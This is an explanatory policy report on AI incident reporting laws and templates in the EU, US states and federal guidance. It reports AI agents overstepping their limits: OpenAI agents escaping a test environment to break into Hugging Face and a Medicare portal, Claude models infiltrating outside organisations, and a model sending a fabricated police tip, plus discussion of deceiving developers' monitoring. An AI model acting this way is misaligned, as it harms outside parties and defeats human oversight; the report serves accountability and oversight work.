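# Incident reports for AI systems: what they must contain, how soon they are due and how they are sent

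## What an AI incident report is and who files one

An AI incident report is a notice, usually from a company to a public authority, that an AI system has caused harm or broken the limits set for it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took non-public files along with public ones. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 84 days later, on 10 September. It sent the report by email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

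Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Whether a report takes too long depends on its purpose, and incident reports serve several purposes that are hard to combine.

### What a report is for

A report can warn people who are still exposed. It can help the authority respond. It can also let others learn enough about the cause that the same failure does not happen again. (The European Commission (2025), in *AI Act*, a notice about its draft reporting guidance, also counts accountability and public trust among the aims.)

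A warning can be short, saying only which system is affected, what to check and whom to contact, but it becomes less useful with each day of delay. Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about, and its staff began to validate this one only on 14 September, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An authority that has to respond also needs to know the scope of the incident, such as whether anyone's medical records got out and whether the agent is still running, and the name of a person who can produce the evidence. A report that others can learn from has to explain the cause, which can take weeks to find. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented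 at its workshop in May 2026, advises against reporting timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August, at least 29 days before the company sent its five-paragraph email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed picture once it had finished investigating, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

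The usual solution is to split the report. The *initial report* gives the first notice and may have many gaps. *Follow-up reports* fill the gaps as the investigation goes on, and the *final report* gives the finished analysis. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows a company to send an incomplete initial report and a complete one afterwards. But if the authority can also fine the company, the company still has a reason to keep the first notice short and vague, which harms the people who most need the warning.

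### The terms

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse leads to harm or breaches the limits set for it. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The same OpenAI agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it reached the Medicare portal. If the run had ended after that failed attempt, it would have been a near miss.

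*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether an incident must have caused actual harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition many others borrow, counts only events that did, as does the EU AI Act. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". None of the laws the paper examines defines the word "incident" by itself; each defines a narrower event and requires reports of that.

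The difference matters in a case like Australia's. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that anyone had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that data had been deleted. It is quite unclear whether anything reportable happened under a definition that counts only harm, but something clearly did under one that also counts breached limits.

The *developer* is the organisation that builds the AI system. EU law uses the term "provider", which also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work. One company can be both, as OpenAI was here, because it had built the agent and was running it internally. The *receiving authority* is the public body the report is sent to.

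### Who reports, and to whom

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides incident reporting into three kinds. Mandatory reporting requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting lets organisations choose whether to report, usually with guidelines to help them. In citizen reporting, also called public reporting, members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report incidents.

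CSET argued that each kind of reporting fails on its own. American healthcare had relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A mandate covers only the incidents its drafters thought to list, so voluntary reports are needed for the rest. CSET therefore wanted all three kinds together, with one central authority setting minimum requirements and an independent board investigating the worst cases. At the time, it found no significant US bill that would do this. Individual states have since introduced mandates, while federal measures are voluntary.

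On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while training or testing AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of AI because an executive order requires them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices put any legal duty to report first, followed by voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses, and then disclosure to the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which would give even the voluntary steps some force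 in court.

Incident reporting is easy to confuse with information sharing, in which companies continuously exchange safety information so that each can protect its own systems. The NIST workshop slides distinguish this from reporting, which goes one way, from industry to an authority, after a qualifying event and within a fixed period. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, runs a sharing channel for vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and takes no part in mandatory reporting. The slides recommend keeping the two activities strictly separate and warn against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. A company that fears triggering that duty will share less.

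Public databases also collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from the news media. These databases can reveal harm that a developer missed or didn't disclose. But someone outside the company has to notice the event first, and even the victim may not notice a quiet intrusion by an agent being tested.

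Notifying the victim is separate from reporting to an authority. OpenAI's email went to a government agency, but that agency was the injured party. The report to an authority came on 15 September, when Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency. Outsiders are affected fairly often. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. The count is his own, and Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject. But he is right to complain that the federal practices ask AI companies to notify affected parties and offer those parties no guidance.

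### The life of a report

Noticing an incident can take longer than everything that follows. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in mid-August, and only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to the TechRadar piece, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

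Developers run automated filters on live use and slower monitors over stored logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That analysis covered production incidents in general, so the figure applies only loosely to runaway agents. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for catching near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries have such systems.

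Next, staff decide whether the event is reportable. They rule out false alarms, grade the severity of what remains, and then compare the facts with the wording of the law. The developer usually makes this decision alone, on evidence that only it holds. If it decides that an event is not reportable, the authority may never learn that the event was considered.

The initial report comes next, and it has to reach a person. In this case, some of the delay was within the Australian government. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 in the morning on 10 September, and the cyber security team at Services Australia saw it at 2.12 the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

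Follow-up reports come next, and in a working system the sender and recipient discuss the incident. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. Services Australia first asked for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting that Bot Mutiny relays. Article 73 requires the developer to investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authority. The developer must also tell the authority before changing the system in any way that could spoil a later search for the cause.

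After the final report closes the investigation, others can learn from the incident only if the findings are shared. Under Article 73, national authorities must notify the European Commission of every serious incident. Under the US practices, lessons should go to model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

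### The regimes and their legal status

Six regimes come up repeatedly below. In the three state laws, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains very large general-purpose models using more than a set amount of computing power.

| Regime | Jurisdiction | Who must report | To whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | EU | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | On paper since 2 August 2026; in practice not before 2 December 2027 |
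| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with Article 55 of the AI Act | EU | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes: the legal duty has applied since 2 August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |
| SB 53 | California | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| RAISE Act | New York | Frontier developers | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | No; from 1 January 2027 |
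| SB 315 | Illinois | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | No; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| Key practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | US (federal) | Nobody; addressed to organisations that train or test AI agents | NIST and NSA | Published 16 October 2026; voluntary |

Published pages disagree about the date in the first row. Many, including a widely used online edition of the Act, still give 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 73. In July 2026, however, the EU passed an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

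The Omnibus postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Article 73 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date. But it binds only the developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part.

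The amended Article 111(2) also points this way. It applies the Act to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. Every system on sale in December 2026 will have been on the market before those dates, so Article 73 applies but, in effect, binds nobody. This is a reading of the text, not a ruling, and a few systems, including those intended for public authorities, follow separate timetables. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, likewise describes the framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 or 2028. Even after the delay ends, a system sold before the new dates and never significantly redesigned can stay outside Article 73 for good.

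The EU duty that already binds companies is Article 55(1)(c), which requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice specifies the contents of these reports. The Commission issued a matching form on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025).

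In the United States, only California's reporting duty is in force. Under the Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review (2026). Like every other mandate in the table, the act places the duty on developers rather than ordinary deployers.

None of these mandates names an authority outside its own territory to receive reports. If all of them had been fully in force in June, OpenAI might have owed California a report on the Medicare intrusion, if it owed one at all, but it would have owed none to Australia. The Australian government wants to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027.

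## Which events must be reported

Whether OpenAI owed California a report on the Medicare intrusion depends on how California defines a reportable event. Lawmakers can define one by its result, such as a death, or by what the AI system did, such as escaping its confined environment. The laws in force rely mostly on results. But most of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 were escapes and intrusions with no known injuries.

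The best-known incident is a good test for each definition. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Several models got out of an environment that should have had no internet access, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that would help them cheat in the evaluation. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part on 21 July.

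### Serious incidents in EU law

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
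- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only actual harm counts, so a developer that finds its hospital software about to recommend a fatal dose and fixes it in time has no serious incident to report. Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, so a power cut that engineers reverse within a day arguably doesn't qualify, however many homes lost power. The wording of the condition on fundamental rights sets no threshold of seriousness. A recruitment system that illegally rejects applicants because of their sex could meet it even if it affects only a few people.

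The words "directly or indirectly" widen the definition considerably. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on that reading withholds treatment, the doctor's decision injures the patient, but the system's error indirectly led to the injury. Without those words, a developer could nearly always argue that an incident fell outside the definition because a human made the final decision.

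For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, which Article 3(49) does not list. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A signatory may therefore have to report an intrusion even if nobody was injured.

This matters for the Hugging Face breach, which is not known to have killed anyone or made anyone ill. It is also hard to call the loss of some test answers serious harm to property. But the breach was clearly a cyberattack involving OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has signed the Code. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The Code's cybersecurity category is the most likely reason, though companies also notify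 authorities out of caution.

However, Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. If only a prototype had broken into Hugging Face, its developer could have argued that the exemption applied. Explicitly including training and evaluation in the reporting duty would remove this doubt.

### Critical safety incidents in state law

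California's SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Only the one about deception can arise without any death, injury or damage.

| Event under SB 53 | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm arising from a risk defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No sign of harm on that scale |
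| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control arguably lost; no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Summaries of the law can mislead on the first row. Under SB 53, access to weights and loss of control must be reported only if they result in death or injury, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) mentions both in one phrase, which could be read as applying that condition only to loss of control. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, SB 53 would not require a report on the theft alone.

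The second row depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. The model must do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done both, but the harm was smaller than the definition requires.

California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. For loss of control, the condition that failed was death or bodily injury. The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, because it requires no injury at all. It has several other conditions:

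- The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer.
- It must use them to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The manner of the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach may not count as deception, because a model can break through a barrier without deceiving the people who put it there. It is less clear that the exception for evaluations would apply, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems, and such a test is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. If the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors, an official could reasonably have decided that SB 53 required a report.

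*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. Both states use California's term, and the clearest differences are procedural. New York sets a shorter deadline, and in Illinois the Attorney General also receives the report.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act close to California's law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also contained a test based on increased risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. The Hugging Face breach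 could well have met the increased-risk test, although the state and the company might have argued about how much risk it demonstrated.

### Control incidents in the federal guidance

US agencies published the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* in October 2026. The document defines an incident by what the agent did. Its ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They advise organisations to define each agent's limits, keep tamper-resistant logs, shut down agents that misbehave, check that containment works before restarting them, and notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised. The practices are mainly meant for highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers can use the practices too.

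The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, as an executive order requires. An agent can therefore cause an "SI control incident" without being smarter than people. The executive order is number 14434, according to the Russian site iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

According to the National Law Review, a *control incident* is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody is harmed and the agent reaches no outside party. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

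The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system causes the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. Other control incidents have little to do with cybersecurity. The document's examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

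An action is *uninstructed* if neither the operator nor any adversary told the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. It also excludes actions caused by a backdoor planted in the model. Suppose hidden text makes a company's agent send money to a stranger. The agent has broken its operator's rules, but the event is not a control incident because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. It would be one if the agent had sent the money without being told to.

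The distinction makes sense because a company that has suffered a prompt injection needs better protection against attackers, whereas one whose agent strayed on its own needs to examine how it trained and contained the agent. The excluded event may still be a cybersecurity incident with its own reporting duties. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering splitting its main guidance on incident response along similar lines, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

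Critics think the line is in the wrong place, or too hard to draw. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot, because the victims of these attacks also need protection. An article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, and relayed in Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, argues that at the start of an investigation, staff usually know which credentials an agent used and what it did, but not why. Both companies sell products for this problem, but the practical point is sound. A company that has to rule out an attacker before reporting may miss the days when a warning would be most useful. An initial report could instead leave the cause open, and a follow-up report could settle it.

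A harder case to classify is an agent that follows its instructions in a setting its operator has misdescribed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had infiltrated three outside organisations during tests. According to TechRadar, Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. If the operator tells a model to attack simulated targets and they turn out to be real, the attack is hard to call uninstructed. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, and the definition covers implicit limits, which presumably include leaving real companies alone, so two careful people could classify the same log differently.

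The Hugging Face breach is much easier to classify. It was clearly a control incident, because the agents left the environment meant to contain them and attacked a company that was not part of their task, and nothing in the disclosed facts suggests that an outsider told them to. However, the agencies published their definition three months after the breach, and it does not require anyone to report.

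### Near misses and incidents in testing

The main argument for wider reporting duties is that the existing ones have revealed so little. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. The investigations that followed some incidents were voluntary and limited in scope. Even when OpenAI notified an authority, EU law did not require an independent external investigation or oblige the company to share what it had learned with other developers.

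Zaheed Kara's brief makes seven recommendations. Mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators should examine any incident or near miss that is serious enough. Developers should preserve specified kinds of data, and there should be more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Governments should pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports. Finally, developers should have to plan fixes, regulators should check that they have made them, and the lessons should reach the rest of the industry.

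The case for requiring reports of near misses is that a weakness that causes no harm one day can cause damage the next. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI's agents "ran a months-long breakout" before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the breakout earlier, an authority might have asked about its containment before the attack. But developers can only report escapes they notice, so the value of near-miss reporting depends on how well they monitor their systems.

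A law that covers only released models would leave out testing, when a new model may be both at its most capable and at its least restricted. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that the federal practices focus particularly on cutting-edge agents that run before release "with reduced safeguards".

OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 in August 2026, and was the first major AI lab to do so, according to Constantin. It wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

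The passage that Engadget quotes calls for monitoring, which helps an authority only if the developer must also report what it finds. The proposed definition covers only intrusions that put confidential information at risk. It would include the Hugging Face breach, but probably not an unauthorised payment or the fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police.

The clause on loss of control in California's SB 53 did not cover the breach because nobody was hurt. Unless legislators remove that condition, the clause will not cover the next such breach either. Adding the words "training and evaluation" to the law would not be enough, because SB 53 has no general exemption for testing; only the clause on deception excludes certain evaluations.

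### Would a lower threshold flood the authorities?

One objection to requiring reports of near misses is that authorities would receive far more reports than they could read, and could easily miss a serious warning. AI agents work fast, and their controls routinely block their actions. Research by BeyondTrust, as reported by Lebanon 24, found that coding agents tried to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. If controls had blocked one command in a thousand for going beyond the task (a hypothetical rate), and each block counted as a near miss, this sample alone would have produced almost 1,300 reports.

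A company that fears a fine has a reason to report anything that might conceivably qualify. It also has a reason to look less carefully for incidents, because each near miss it finds creates more work and legal exposure. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

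These worries apply much more to near misses than to completed escapes and intrusions. The same sponsored article cites a lab that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar thinks the true number of unauthorised agent actions in training and evaluation between July and October was most likely over 80, well above the number disclosed. Eighty would be about 20 a month, which an authority with a handful of competent staff could read. Better monitoring will presumably uncover more, but there would have to be many times as many before volume became a good reason to leave these events out.

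Near misses need a careful definition. When a reliable control refuses an agent's request for a file, there may be nothing to learn. But if the control fails and the agent stops only because it runs out of time, the developer has found a weakness that could lead to an incident next time. The federal wording suggests this distinction by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but a statute with penalties would need to draw it more precisely.

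Another reply is that not every event needs the same kind of report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. But it treats the threshold for mandatory reports and whether to provide voluntary channels as separate design choices. A government could require prompt reports of actual escapes and accept voluntary or batched reports of near misses. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and batched reports could possibly be included in these.

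Requiring immediate reports of completed escapes and intrusions, and quarterly summaries of most near misses, fits the evidence better than a single low threshold. There have been few enough completed escapes and intrusions for an authority to examine each one, and several have affected outsiders. Near misses are useful mainly for showing patterns, which an authority can study in a quarterly summary. A few near misses would still deserve an immediate report, such as when someone notices by chance that an agent has already left its test environment.

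### Has California changed the law?

California had not changed SB 53's definition by November 2026, when it published proposals to do so. Newsom had signed two AI safety bills in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, but CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as laws about auditors and independent assessment. He also ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

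The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include expanding safety incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026) and setting a much shorter deadline for critical safety incidents. They have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

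## What the report must say

California's SB 53 tells the state's Office of Emergency Services to collect only four items in an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer can cover all four in a paragraph.

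The EU asks for much more, and has one form for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. The form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act*, seems to exist only as a draft. The Commission published it for comment in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) expected the final accompanying guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. But the Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered only drafts at the end of May 2026, and there is no sign of a final version since. The Commission has less reason to hurry now that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

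The form for general-purpose models follows the Code of Practice, which lists nine items. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets them out. This list matters more for now because the reporting duty it supports already applies to companies.

Three other lists have no legal force. The OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025. CSET, which had already argued for hybrid reporting, published a set of key components for mandatory reports the same year. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission, OECD and CSET schemes in July 2026 and then wrote their own template.

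| Scheme | Times | System | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Date of the incident | Whether the incident was associated with internal use | No separate item; the reasons the event qualifies | No separate item; a short, plain statement |
| European Commission, draft for high-risk systems | Start, end, detection, awareness that the incident was reportable, filing | EU database number, name, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | Legal category of harm; estimated number of users affected | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report |
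| Code of Practice | Start and end, or best approximations | Model involved, and the evidence of its involvement | Resulting harm; victim or affected group | Chain of events at first, root cause analysis later |
| OECD framework | Timeline | Context of use, autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Type and severity; groups affected, such as children or businesses | Direct cause or contributing factor, with detailed categories |
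| CSET | Timeline | Technical documents about the system, its model and its data | Type, severity, frequency, whether it can be remedied; who was affected | Detailed categories from the start |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Start, detection, end, filing | Model name and version, intended and actual use, configuration, links to other systems | Type; parties affected; numbers of users and non-users; economic damage | Suspected factors, as tick-boxes and a description |

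Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a lack of agreement about what a report is for. A form that only has to flag incidents for investigation can be short. The authority needs different information if it wants to find the cause from the report itself or spot patterns across many reports. The Commission's draft mostly helps an inspector find the right product, whereas the OECD wants to know how people were using the system. Yet the European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that it seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible.

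The EU's form also seems to be based on one for physical goods. It asks for a lot number, a firmware version and the date on which the "manufacturer" became aware that the incident was reportable, although the AI Act calls that company the provider.

### Times

A useful report states at least when the incident started, when someone detected it, when staff contained it and when the company filed the report. From these times, an authority can work out how long the incident lasted, how long it went unnoticed and how long the company waited to report it.

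The European Commission's draft has a field for the "date and time of detection", but the specified format has room only for the date. An agent can do a lot in an hour, and the date alone may not show whether staff caught the problem in ten minutes or left the agent running all day. The draft has a separate field for when the company realised that the incident was reportable, which is useful because it shows how much of a delay was spent deciding whether the law applied.

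Every time given in a report needs a time zone. OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September. If that is Canberra time, as seems likely, it was 9.42 am on 9 September in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The sender and the recipient could each record the correct local date and still differ by a day on when the report was made. The simplest remedy is to give every time in coordinated universal time (UTC), the standard from which time zones are measured.

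A good entry also identifies the clock that recorded the time. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that security incidents involving AI agents can run across several machines at once, with delays between them and clocks that don't match. If one server's clock is three minutes fast, the combined logs may show a file leaving before the agent asked for it. An investigator can check and correct the order of events if the entry reads "21:40 UTC, from the payment company's server log" but not if it reads "around 9.40 pm".

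The end of an incident is harder to define than its start. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In their own template, it is the day the system returned to normal functioning. The Code of Practice calls an incident resolved when the developer has taken measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, according to the glossary reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu. These dates can be months apart. For example, an agent that steals a customer list may be switched off the same afternoon, while the list circulates for years. Neither the Commission's draft nor the template of Sidhu and colleagues has a separate field for containment, and both would be better with one.

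The entry for detection should also record who noticed the incident, because a company whose own monitor detected it is in a different position from one that heard about it from an outsider. The Commission's draft has a field for the person who first reported the incident. The Code requires signatories to give downstream developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

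### The system

The name of a model rarely identifies what failed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of forms for reporting AI flaws, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families and versions, has different modes, and can be reached through a website, an *API* (a connection for other software) or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need the model, version, access channel and location to fix a problem. Most of the forms in the study have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

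A good entry gives the exact version of the system and how staff had configured it, including the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which safeguards were on, and which tools and accounts the system could use. For an incident in testing, the entry should give the company's internal name for the build so that investigators can match it to the right logs. A prototype will normally have no number in the EU database and perhaps no public name.

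Sidhu and colleagues ask for both the intended and the actual use, which is a good way to expose a mismatch. If a company sold a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and a clinic used it to sort patients by urgency, the two answers will show an important part of what went wrong.

Some incidents involve more than one system. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission's drafts assume a single system and a single occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. A report on any one of those algorithms might accurately describe it as having worked as designed.

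The objection also applies to simpler cases. Several of OpenAI's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the Commission's draft has only one set of boxes for the system. Sidhu and colleagues let the reporter repeat those boxes for each system known to have contributed and mark which was the main one. That would work for OpenAI's models, but it would help less with the fuel market, where no single company can see all the systems involved and an authority would have to combine reports from several companies.

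### Harm

A harm entry should state what kind of harm occurred, who suffered it, how many people it affected, how serious it was and whether it can be undone. It must also distinguish harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred.

In its draft, the Commission asks for the estimated number of *users* affected. For the Medicare intrusion, that number could well be zero, because neither Services Australia nor its patients were using OpenAI's agent. Agents that exceed their limits tend to harm people who never chose to use them. Sidhu and colleagues solve this problem by counting users and non-users separately.

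Severity is easier to judge from specific facts than from adjectives. If a report says that a clinic cancelled 31 appointments and rebooked 28 of them within a week, the authority can tell how bad the disruption was and how much of it the clinic has already put right. It can't tell either from "significant disruption to patient care". CSET's scheme, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, also covers whether harm can be remedied and how often it occurs. Several of these details may be hard to assess when the company first reports, so Sidhu and colleagues suggest making such fields optional or leaving them to a follow-up.

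Actual and potential harm belong in separate sentences. Suppose an agent copied 200 files and also held a password that would have let it delete them. A report that mentions only the copying makes the containment failure look trivial, but one that combines the two in one sentence may lead the authority to think that files are missing. The template of Sidhu and colleagues has no box for a breach of limits that harmed nobody, so the reporter would have to tick "other". Many of the incidents disclosed in 2026 were such breaches.

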